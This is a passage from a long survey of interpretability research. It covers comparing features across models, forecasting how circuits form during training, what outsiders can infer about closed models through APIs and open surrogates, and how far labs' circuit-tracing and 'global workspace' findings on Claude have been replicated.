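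This measure can underestimate or overestimate how much two models have in common. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the original training objective can label a feature as exclusive to a chat model even though the base model has it too. They suggest that keeping only the strongest activations in each batch may help, because features then have to compete. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports the opposite error in a comparison of two models trained separately from scratch, one of which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The standard objective seemed to overestimate how much the two had in common, and their features did not separate clearly into shared and model-specific groups.

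The second error is more serious, because a newly trained model starts from new random weights and its activations may differ a lot from the old model's. Crosscoders can still be trained on pairs of separately trained models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then steered the models with features that seemed to explain differences in behaviour, to check that the features had the expected effect.

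In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary that can be extended to models released later. They trained it on four language models of about a billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. These models split text into tokens differently, so the team compared activations at points in the text where all four had finished a token. In half of the training steps, they selected the active features using only one model, so the finished dictionary works without the other three. Its explained variance averaged 0.803, compared with 0.831 for separate autoencoders trained on each model.

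The team then froze the dictionary and attached new models, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. One was Hunyuan-1.8B, which Tencent released after the dictionary was finished. The frozen dictionary reconstructed Hunyuan's activations as well as an autoencoder trained for that model alone. If the features keep their meaning, descriptions written for the first four models also apply to the fifth and don't have to be written again.

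The evidence that features keep their meaning across models is partial. Under the strictest labelling method Ognev and colleagues used, just 17 per cent of the tested features had a description that was clear in at least one model. For these, the description usually fitted the other models fairly well. The features' effects were less consistent. When the team scored how strongly each labelled feature affects a model's output, the average correlation between models was 0.48. They conclude that the models share a vocabulary of features but use it partly in their own ways.

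Training also pushes a new model to activate the features that the original models use, so some of the agreement results from the training itself. A good control would be to attach a transformer with random weights and test whether it fits the frozen dictionary just as well.

### Forecasting a circuit from its cause

Researchers can translate a finding to a new model only after that model exists. If they know what causes a circuit to form, they can predict before the next training run whether it will produce the circuit. The strongest evidence for a cause comes from changing it during training.

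Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this for grammar in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT develops attention heads that attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours. In "birds build ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "build". The team measured this syntactic attention by checking how often the word a head attended to most was the one a grammarian would link.

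In three runs with different seeds, syntactic attention rose abruptly at a consistent point in training, during a steep fall in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This order suggests that the syntactic attention heads lead to the ability, but something else happening at the same time could also cause both.

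To find out, the team added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically linked words)

When the team penalized syntactic attention throughout training (positive λ), the models never made the jump in grammatical ability. When the team rewarded it throughout (negative λ), the models improved sooner but ended up worse than ordinary ones. Penalizing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave better models at 100,000 steps, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

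The likely reason is that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which appears at around step 6,000 when syntactic attention is suppressed. When the suppression continued past this point, the models performed worse and syntactic attention stayed blocked for a long time. A forecast therefore has to account for when things happen in training as well as the contents of the training data.

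The experiment is good evidence that BERT needs attention between grammatically linked words. It is weaker evidence that BERT needs specialised heads, because the added term penalises this attention in whichever head it is strongest, and a model that can't attend to linked words has less information for making predictions. Someone training another BERT could expect the heads to appear before grammatical ability, but couldn't tell from the heads how good that ability would be, because the team found no correlation across seeds between a model's amount of syntactic attention and its abilities.

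### Holding part of a circuit fixed during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how a single circuit forms. They trained small two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by a label, then a new drawing of one of them, and the model has to give its label. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so instead of memorising them the model has to look back at the earlier examples, as an induction head does.

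The models first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

The team's main tool was clamping, overwriting chosen activations with set values throughout training. If a researcher clamps one part of a circuit so that it works from the first step, the model only has to learn the rest. The time this takes shows how much the clamped part had been delaying the circuit's formation.

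The team identified three parts that each improve smoothly. Two help the head find the right earlier character, and the third copies its label to the output, which researchers had often assumed was easy. The sudden jump seems to come from how the parts combine. As a rough illustration, if the model succeeds only when all three parts work, and they work independently, raising each part's success rate from 50 to 90 per cent raises the model's from 12.5 to about 73 per cent.

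Knowing how training data affect each of the three parts is a better basis for a forecast than knowing that induction heads usually appear early. When the team changed the training data, the jump occurred at a different time, and they could explain the shift by how the data affected each part. Someone planning a run on new data could ask which of the three parts will be harder to learn from those data.

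The forecast would still not be enough to predict which head will perform the task. When the team trained models with only one of the eight second-layer heads switched on, every head learned the task, though later than the full model did. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full model, but the second head to emerge there was the third slowest when trained alone. All these models had the same starting weights, so even knowing those weights completely would only partly predict which heads perform the task.

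Anyone checking such a forecast would also have to account for backup heads. Removing the strongest head from the finished model lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the weaker heads compensated.

### From explaining models to forecasting them

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML conference paper, that the whole field should aim to make forecasts. They list three abilities, in order of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of a model before training finishes, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a run that reliably produces the property. They observe that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. In their view, a claim about one numbered neuron "captures an implementation detail rather than a stable phenomenon".

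Their main example of success is scaling laws, which predict a model's final loss from its size and the computing budget. Developers use them to plan training runs. But loss is an average over all the text a model reads, and it changes smoothly with size. A circuit may depend on a few attention heads out of hundreds, so success in predicting loss is only weak evidence that circuits can be predicted too.

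Their account of research on memorisation is a closer parallel. One group predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods did. Circuit researchers could make and test similar predictions, but few do.

Bali's study already has a small example of the third ability, since weight decay made attention heads recur more consistently in some models. But the experiments on causes have all used small models. BERT has 12 layers, and Singh's models have two layers and learned a single artificial task. A language model learns thousands of things at once, and a change that speeds up one circuit may slow down another, as happened with BERT's two strategies.

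### Searching each new model from scratch

If software can find the circuits in any new model within hours, developers might not need to translate old findings or forecast new ones. Trott replies that a theory of what makes two models alike is itself a sign of scientific progress. Trott also argues that automated searches would produce many results about individual models, and researchers would need a common vocabulary to describe how the models are alike and how they differ.

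The first reply won't persuade someone who only wants to know how the next model works. They can accept that a theory would be an achievement and still prefer to run the search.

The second is stronger because of what happened with the arithmetic networks. All 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained matched the earlier, incomplete descriptions, so automated searches for the properties in those descriptions would only have found more matches. Finding what the descriptions left out required a theory of how the neurons combine.

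Current tools for finding circuits in language models often return different connections when rerun on the same model. Researchers need some idea of what should stay the same to judge whether a difference between two results matters.

Current tools also examine only the behaviour that the user chooses, so they won't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to test. Findings from earlier models can suggest what to test. For example, if a previous model had a circuit for recognising that it was being tested, researchers should look for one in its successor.

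Biderman and colleagues reply to a broader version of the objection, that AI systems might automate research altogether. They warn that if the research process becomes a black box, developers will iterate faster on models whose failures they still don't understand. This is a fair warning about automated research that only makes models better, but it applies less to circuit discovery, because people are meant to read and check its output.

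The objection holds when a developer has the weights and wants to know how one particular model performs a task. A forecast or a translated feature can suggest which heads to examine first and save some computing time, but if an intervention contradicts the suggestion, the intervention result should take precedence. The case for a general theory is strongest when researchers can't intervene on the model because it doesn't exist yet or they can't get its weights.

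### A claim that can fail

A finding is easiest to reuse when its author says which models it covers and what would prove it wrong. Trott's results on previous-token heads are suitable material, because nine runs of the same small model have already shown what varies. A researcher could make the following claim about every model with the Pythia-14M architecture, trained on the published data with the published recipe, whatever its seed:

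1. The highest share of attention that any head gives to the previous token rises fastest between steps 512 and 2,000.
2. At the end of training, the head with the highest share is in layer 3 or layer 4.
3. Models usually predict the second copy of a repeated random sequence better than the first. Overwriting the outputs of the three heads with the highest shares removes at least half of this improvement, and overwriting three other heads chosen at random removes less on average.

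The first two parts come from patterns Trott observed. The third is new and is the only part that tests what the heads do. It overwrites three heads at once because Singh's team found several previous-token heads in one small model, each able to supply induction heads by itself. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, so the researcher has to fix it before looking at any results.

The claim says nothing about larger models, other tokenizers or other training text. It also doesn't say which numbered head will do the job.

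None of the ten published runs of Pythia-14M is a fair test of the claim, because the claim came from nine of them and Rivière and Trott have already examined the heads of the tenth. The researcher should therefore publish the claim first, then train an eleventh run with a new seed that changes both the starting weights and the order of the training text. If the strongest previous-token head in that run is in layer 2, the second part of the claim is false as stated, even if the other two parts hold.

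Passing would be weaker evidence, because a tenth success after nine barely lowers the share of runs that could still lack a property. A researcher could go further without training anything by testing the one model size in the PolyPythias suite that Trott left out. Its ten runs are already public and would show whether the timing in the first part also holds for a model outside the original claim.

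## What outsiders can infer about closed models

Anyone can download Pythia-14M and check a claim about its previous-token heads. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because it returns only text and sometimes a few probabilities. They can study those outputs or a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for the closed one. Michaelov and colleagues argue that the outputs alone support very few conclusions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how well surrogates work.

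### Companies change and retire their models

Replies that a researcher collected last month are evidence about a model today only if the model hasn't changed. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly and, at least in the past, has not announced every change. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of identifying prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so researchers can no longer test them to find out what changed.

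*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways a company can alter a model: further training, quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits), distillation into a smaller model, and changes to the instructions the model receives before the user's text.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. An API (application programming interface) lets software send text to a model on a company's servers. Every hour for more than four months, the team sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from 10 providers and requested a one-token reply. They recorded the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the team compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far outside a service's usual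 variation.

The team found 37 suspected changes. The providers Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Surprisingly, 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. This partly reflects which services the team monitored, but the rate of change was also higher for these models. The services run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had about one change for every four years of combined monitoring, compared with about one a year for the other seven providers.

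Chauvin's results show that renting access to a hosted copy of an open-weight model often doesn't resolve the versioning problem, and that a researcher who needs a fixed version has to download the weights. Michaelov and colleagues say that renting does resolve it, and suggest it for researchers who can't run the model themselves.

The same results are more encouraging about some closed models, since OpenAI's 19 services showed no detectable change. But the method would miss a change that appears only later in a reply. It also works only where a provider returns log-probabilities, and 23 per cent of the services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned them.

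### The model is only part of the system

Michaelov's next premise is that an outsider talking to a closed model is usually talking to a larger system that contains it. The company may add a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), filter the reply, let the model search the web, or combine several models. The outsider can't tell which part produced a given behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

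A language model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so someone who saw the correct sums and proposed an addition circuit to explain them might be explaining the calculator's output. A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X.

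Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to solve this. The company could offer the language model by itself, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. Otherwise, researchers can at best evaluate a fixed version of the whole product, without learning why it behaves as it does.

### What a reply leaves out

The remaining difficulty is the information restriction problem. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a text about Marissa, who forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water". A closed model may output only "clothes", which doesn't reveal either probability. Asking the model to state the probabilities doesn't help, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes.

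Some APIs return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. According to Chauvin and colleagues, researchers have used these to recover the width of a closed model's internal vectors and the layer that turns the final vector into token scores. But this information covers only the last step of the computation, not the attention heads or MLP layers.

### Which research goals each kind of access supports

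Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models are adequate for showing that some system can do a task, since a single success proves that, and for proposing solutions that people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs.

A closed model could be used for evaluation if its version were fixed. Comparing models would require both fixed versions and a solution to the credit assignment problem, and explaining behaviour from inputs and outputs would require solving all three problems. Outsiders cannot study a closed model's circuits.

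Open weights are enough for all these purposes except studying circuits, for which they are only sometimes enough. With the weights, a researcher can show by ablation that a particular head continues repeated patterns. To find out why the head formed, they may also need the training data, the code and snapshots from training. To find out whether it forms reliably, they need several runs with different seeds.

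Trott acknowledges that extra seeds are unavailable for most models. He adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. A circuit found in every open-weight model examined so far could therefore be absent from a closed model trained differently.

Some object to Michaelov's argument because the most capable models are often closed. Michaelov and colleagues reply that such claims of superiority depend on comparisons closed models don't support, so reported performance alone is a poor reason to choose one. This is persuasive for a researcher who wants to learn about language models in general and can choose which to study, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to assess a particular product. Michaelov and colleagues accept research on deployed products for purposes like this, since even one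 harmful reply can matter. But an auditor who wants to know the mechanism behind that reply may have only a surrogate model to examine.

### Measuring a surrogate through an API

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested surrogates on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage. They instructed each model to answer "true" or "false", then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how far the answer shifted. If two models rely on the same evidence, their answers should shift in the same way.

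The study uses eleven models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families. The team ran five open-weight models itself, Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. It accessed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models through APIs.

A model's answer is measured by its log-odds, the log-probability of "true" minus the log-probability of "false". A positive value means the model gives "true" the higher probability. The table shows an invented example using natural logarithms.

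| Prompt | Probability of "true" | Probability of "false" | Log-odds | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | |
| Without sentence 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 2.67 |
| Without sentence 2 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 2.69 | 0.20 |

Sentence 1 accounts for most of the model's preference for "true", and sentence 2 hardly matters.

Log-odds are useful because they connect an API's output to the inside of the model. If *z* is the model's final vector and *u* is the vector it uses to score a token, the token's log-probability is *z*·*u* − *C*. The constant *C* depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, which an API doesn't reveal, but it is the same for every token and cancels in the subtraction:

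log P(true) − log P(false) = *z*·(*u*_true − *u*_false)

An outsider who sees two log-probabilities can therefore measure the closed model's final vector along one direction, the one that separates the two answers.

The team compared two models using r², the square of the correlation between their numbers. It is 1 if one model's numbers are an exact straight-line function of the other's, such as double the value plus one, and 0 if the two have no straight-line relationship. An r² of 0.40 means that a straight-line function of one model's numbers accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in the other's. Scale doesn't affect r², which matters here because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of Llama-3.1-8B stay below 10.

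### Agreement on answers and on evidence

For pairs of an open and a closed model, the median r² was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for the effects of removing sentences. The r² for effects ranged from 0.031 to 0.555 across these pairs, and the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every model it was paired with. Pairs of open models had nearly the same medians, 0.650 and 0.399, so being closed did not by itself make a model harder to predict.

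The team counted the three larger Llama models as closed because it reached them through an API, although their weights are public. Half of the 30 open–closed pairs therefore include no truly closed model. In a later breakdown, Qwen-14B matched GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 less well than it matched the Llama models, so the median of 0.404 may be slightly too high for models whose weights aren't public.

Random variation does not explain the modest agreement. Five more runs of every model agreed closely enough that any pair of models could have reached at least 0.913. Shuffling the effects among comparable sentences, which shows how much agreement arises without any shared reading of the text, gave 0.175, nearly all of it from removing the question. With only passage sentences, shuffling gave 0.017, while the real median for open–closed pairs was 0.365.

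The repeats also provided an example of the versioning problem. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five, but these correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier. The team attributes the difference to a change in the hosted model.

When the team removed single words instead of sentences, median agreement for open–closed pairs fell to 0.130. Models with similar predictions also responded differently to a change in system prompt. On a harder reasoning benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an r² of about 0.84 on predictions, but at most 0.095 on how those predictions shifted when the team replaced the system prompt.

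### Holding the right answer fixed

Chlenski and colleagues conclude from results like these that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons. But the comparison between 0.669 and 0.404 exaggerates the gap. Suppose two models each score about +5 when the answer is true and about −5 when it is false, with small variations that are unrelated between the models. Over all the questions, r² is close to 1, although the models have nothing in common beyond being right. Over only the questions whose answer is true, r² is close to 0.

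The effect of removing a sentence compares a model with itself on one question, so the difference between the two groups of questions largely cancels. The team therefore recalculated both measures with the right answer held fixed. These are the medians for open–closed pairs:

| Questions | r² for predictions | r² for effects of removal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Answer is true | 0.429 | 0.388 |
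| Answer is false | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Answer is true, both models right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Answer is false, both models right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

When the answer is held fixed, the gap almost disappears. It reverses when the team keeps only questions that both models got right, but this reversal is weak evidence. The log-odds for correct answers to true questions are all positive, and restricting a variable's range this way tends to lower its r². The team offers the comparison only as a diagnostic.

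Models agree moderately on which sentences matter, and their high agreement on predictions mostly comes from knowing the right answers. Agreement on predictions is still a good way to choose a surrogate. Ranking all 55 pairs of models by agreement on predictions gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement on effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### Attention agreed but explained little

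The team could also inspect attention in the five open models. It averaged each model's attention over all heads and layers to measure how much the model attended to each sentence when producing its answer. These measurements were similar across models, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention to a sentence explained almost none of the effect that removing the sentence had on another model, with a median r² of 0.002.

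Part of this failure was inevitable, because attention is never negative, whereas removing a sentence can push the answer either way. When the team looked only at the size of the effect, attention explained about 20 per cent of the variation, and about 14 per cent on passage sentences alone. Attention therefore gives some indication of how much a sentence matters, but almost none of which answer it supports.

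Chlenski and colleagues call the pattern an "access–validity inversion", because the measurements that require the most access to a model agreed best but predicted causal effects worst. The name is too sweeping, since another internal measurement, how far a model's final vector moves when a sentence is removed, explained 42.5 per cent of the size of the effect in other models on passage sentences. The attention result is also an average over all the heads. It supports the caution about comparing heads by their attention patterns, as Bali and colleagues did, but it doesn't show that the pattern of a single well-chosen head is equally uninformative.

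### When a surrogate finds the right sentence

Agreement varies widely between questions, which the average does not show. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell from the surrogate alone when its explanation would also hold for the closed model. They used a measure they call support, which is how strongly the surrogate's answer depends on a single sentence of the passage.

Qwen-14B, used as a surrogate, picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 per cent of the time on the third of questions where Qwen-14B had the highest support, and 47 per cent of the time on the rest. On the high-support questions, guessing at random would succeed 29 per cent of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would succeed 63 per cent of the time. The surrogate therefore improves on word overlap, but word overlap, which requires no model, achieves most of the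 surrogate's gain over guessing. The pattern held for all six models accessed through APIs, and also when Llama-3.1-8B was the surrogate. The surrogate's confidence in its answer did not help predict whether it would pick the right sentence.

This works mainly when the answer is true, because the passage usually states a true answer in one sentence. A false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and removing a sentence can't reveal that.

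Auditors most need a surrogate to explain a closed model's errors, but it can help only if it makes the same errors. When the closed model was wrong and Qwen made the same mistake, the two relied on the same sentence in 66 to 80 per cent of high-support cases. When Qwen instead gave the right answer, the figure was 40 to 49 per cent, no better than on questions with low support.

### From sentences to circuits

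Chlenski and colleagues studied tasks with a short list of possible answers, while most people use language models to write open-ended text. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 models, which they say expose no log-probabilities, and the truly closed models they tested all date from 2024 or 2025. Theirs seems to be the only direct test so far of open surrogates against closed targets.

The evidence also lacks a comparison between copies of the same model trained from different seeds. Running one model again shows how much of the disagreement is noise, but not how much two such copies would disagree. Copies of Pythia that differed only in their seeds often gave different answers to individual questions, so they might also disagree about which sentences matter. Until someone measures this, nobody can say how much of the gap between a surrogate and a closed model comes from their different recipes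 and how much from variation between training runs.

The largest gap is that removing a sentence shows whether a model's answer depends on it, but not which heads carried the information. Two models that react the same way to losing a sentence may therefore use different circuits. If they react differently, an account of how one reaches its answer can't be fully right for the other.

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down which algorithm a closed model uses by testing it on inputs where two candidate algorithms would give different answers. In Sun and Toneva's list task, for example, the duplicate check accepts [1, 2, 4] and the sorting method rejects it. If a closed model consistently rejects lists like this, it can't be relying on the duplicate check alone, provided that the language model itself produced the answer and not a connected tool.

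## What laboratories disclose, and the case for and against secrecy

A laboratory can run tests on its own closed model that outsiders can't, so most public knowledge of the circuits inside closed models comes from the companies that own them. How far anyone else can check those companies' findings depends on what they release with them.

### Weights, recipes and methods

A laboratory may withhold a model's weights, its training data and recipe, or the methods it used to interpret the model, and each omission prevents a different check.

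| What the laboratory withholds | Check that outsiders can't make | Question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rerunning the analysis on the same model | Does the model work as the paper claims? |
| Training data and recipe | Retraining the model with a new seed or one deliberate change | Would the circuit form again, and what makes it form? |
| Methods (code, trained dictionaries, failed attempts) | Applying the same method to another model | Does the finding come from the model or from the method? |

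Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can ablate an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B, but because it doesn't publish the training data, nobody outside Meta can train a second copy to see whether the head forms again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps their weights private but has released code for some of its interpretability methods.

A trained dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, takes a model's activations as input, so an outsider who had Claude's dictionary but not Claude could do little with it. Releasing a dictionary helps outsiders most when the model's weights are also public, because few of them can afford to train one for a large model.

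*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) presents ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Anthropic's researchers, who said their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without that figure, a reader might overlook the failed attempts and take the ten clear circuits to be typical.

### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind those investigations in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer model. The transcoder reads the residual stream at each layer, turns it into a long list of mostly inactive features, and uses those features to reconstruct the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

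The team then fixes the attention patterns at the values they take on one prompt. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a weight. If a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say D" feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the "say D" feature's input. The team draws these effects as a graph and prunes the weak ones to get a proposed circuit. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a feature for its first letter.

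Ameisen and colleagues disclose gaps in their method. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. The graphs include correction terms that make the output match on the prompt under study, but the model may still reach that output by a different mechanism. The graphs also don't explain why an attention head attends where it does, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. To test a graph, the team changes a feature in the real model and checks whether later features respond as predicted. They generally did, with some deviations.

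To help others replicate the work, the team shared guidance on building transcoders, details of the pruning method and the code for its graph viewer. These materials don't include either model's weights, the trained transcoders or the code that trained them. Outsiders could therefore apply the method to other models, but they would have to write much of the code themselves.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) narrowed the gap by announcing a library that produces such graphs for open-weight models, along with an interface on Neuronpedia. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library, which lets a researcher trace a circuit, share it and test it by changing feature values. Its graphs for Gemma-2-2B depend on transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

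### What the replications confirmed

By August 2025, several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, according to *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B first activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", but it also has shortcut paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) lists transcoders and training code released with the post, so outsiders no longer had to train every dictionary themselves.

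This is good evidence that the method works on other models and that two-step recall isn't peculiar to Claude. It can't confirm the original paper's claims about Haiku. The replications are also less independent than the list of organisations suggests, because the original method's two lead authors co-wrote the post. The open models were small, so their behaviours were less "exciting", in the post's word, than Haiku's.

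Replication on open models also exposed a weakness in the method. Other researchers had found that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, much as small networks trained on modular addition do. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training a transcoder preserves the information in a model's activations but not their geometry, which the transcoder can "shatter".

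Ameisen and colleagues used their own method to explain how their models add small numbers. Only someone with the weights can determine whether those models also contain a helix that the method missed.

Goodfire's work on GPT-2 shows the value of having more than one group study a model, because their findings can be compared. The company applied transcoders to the greater-than task, on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some features were active only for years ending close to 11, and promoted larger numbers. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Earlier researchers had found a rather different circuit for the same task in GPT-2. The joint post attributes much of the difference to how sparse transcoders divide up a computation.

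### Does the rhyme finding hold elsewhere?

One of the best-known claims about Haiku is that it plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a feature for "rabbit" influenced the line before Haiku reached that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested the claim on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

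They divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit it. They found both over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Only the largest Qwen model usually got this right when the answer was "an", and switching off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

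For couplets, they collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted features for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so they plan ahead. That rate is substantial, because the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes only about 60 per cent of the time.

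To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the line written under steering, then asked the steered model to complete each. If the model had written the new line to fit the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more easily when completing that line. It did about equally well on both, so there was little backward planning.

The result could mean that Haiku plans better because it is more capable, which fits the trend across the Qwen models, or that the experiments differ in some way that matters. For example, the rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them. Running the same test on Haiku would distinguish these explanations, but only Anthropic can do that. Hanna and Ameisen faced a similar constraint even with open models, because no transcoders existed for comparably capable models from other families.

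### The "global workspace" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic made the broader claim that a small set of directions in a model's residual stream holds the concepts the model can talk about and reason with. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the brain.

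The method, the Jacobian lens, asks what a model would be more likely to say if its activations changed slightly. Suppose that raising one activation by 0.01 raises the score for the word "spider" by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another. The effects per unit are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. The lens averages effects like these over a thousand texts and over all later positions in each:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*), over texts and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

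*h*(*t*) is the residual stream at position *t* in some layer, and *h*_final is the residual stream near the end of the model. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the words in the lens include steps Claude never writes down. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens along the way. When the researchers replace the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer becomes 6. When they remove the workspace, Claude still writes fluently, but its multi-step reasoning drops to near zero.

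Anthropic released code for the core methods and a demonstration on open-weight models, and published commentaries by outside experts. It did not release the weights of Sonnet 4.5. The code came out at once, whereas the code for the first circuit-tracing paper came two months later. The method also takes far fewer resources to apply than the one in that paper.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed one of the commentaries in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic sent him an advance draft, and he and two junior researchers repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts of 128 tokens. The table compares a selection of the results.

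| Experiment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the word a model has silently chosen | It reports the new word | Weak effect in the same direction |
| Ask it to hold a concept in mind while copying a text | The concept appears in the lens | Moderate success |
| Swap an intermediate fact, such as the country in a question about its capital | The answer changes | The answer changes, but swapping the answer directly works better |
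| Find or swap the planned rhyme in a poem | The whole line changes | Failed |
| Read the intermediate steps of a sum | They appear in the right order | Failed |

Tests with other languages and with misspelt words also replicated. Nanda concludes that his team reproduced the core claims, and says the failures may be due to the team's own mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because the evidence he had found most convincing in Claude was about intermediate steps in chains of facts, poetry and arithmetic. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed in Qwen, and the results on chains of facts could have a simpler explanation. "France" and "Paris" may lie in related directions, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. Nanda thinks the Claude results rule this out for Claude, but it remains possible for Qwen.

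The replication therefore supports the claim that the lens reads something real in more than one model. The evidence that models reason through this space still comes mainly from Anthropic. Outsiders can make some progress on testing that second claim without access to Claude, by trying harder problems on stronger open models. Nanda's team fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour on eight graphics processors, but did little to check the result.

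### What released code settles

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens, an older and simpler method, at all 11 layers tested. It did worse even at predicting words further ahead, where it should be strongest. Too little data is unlikely to be the cause, since fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference, and Nanda writes in a commentary that ten texts are nearly as good as a thousand. GPT-2 may be too small to have such a workspace, or the post's implementation may differ from Anthropic's.

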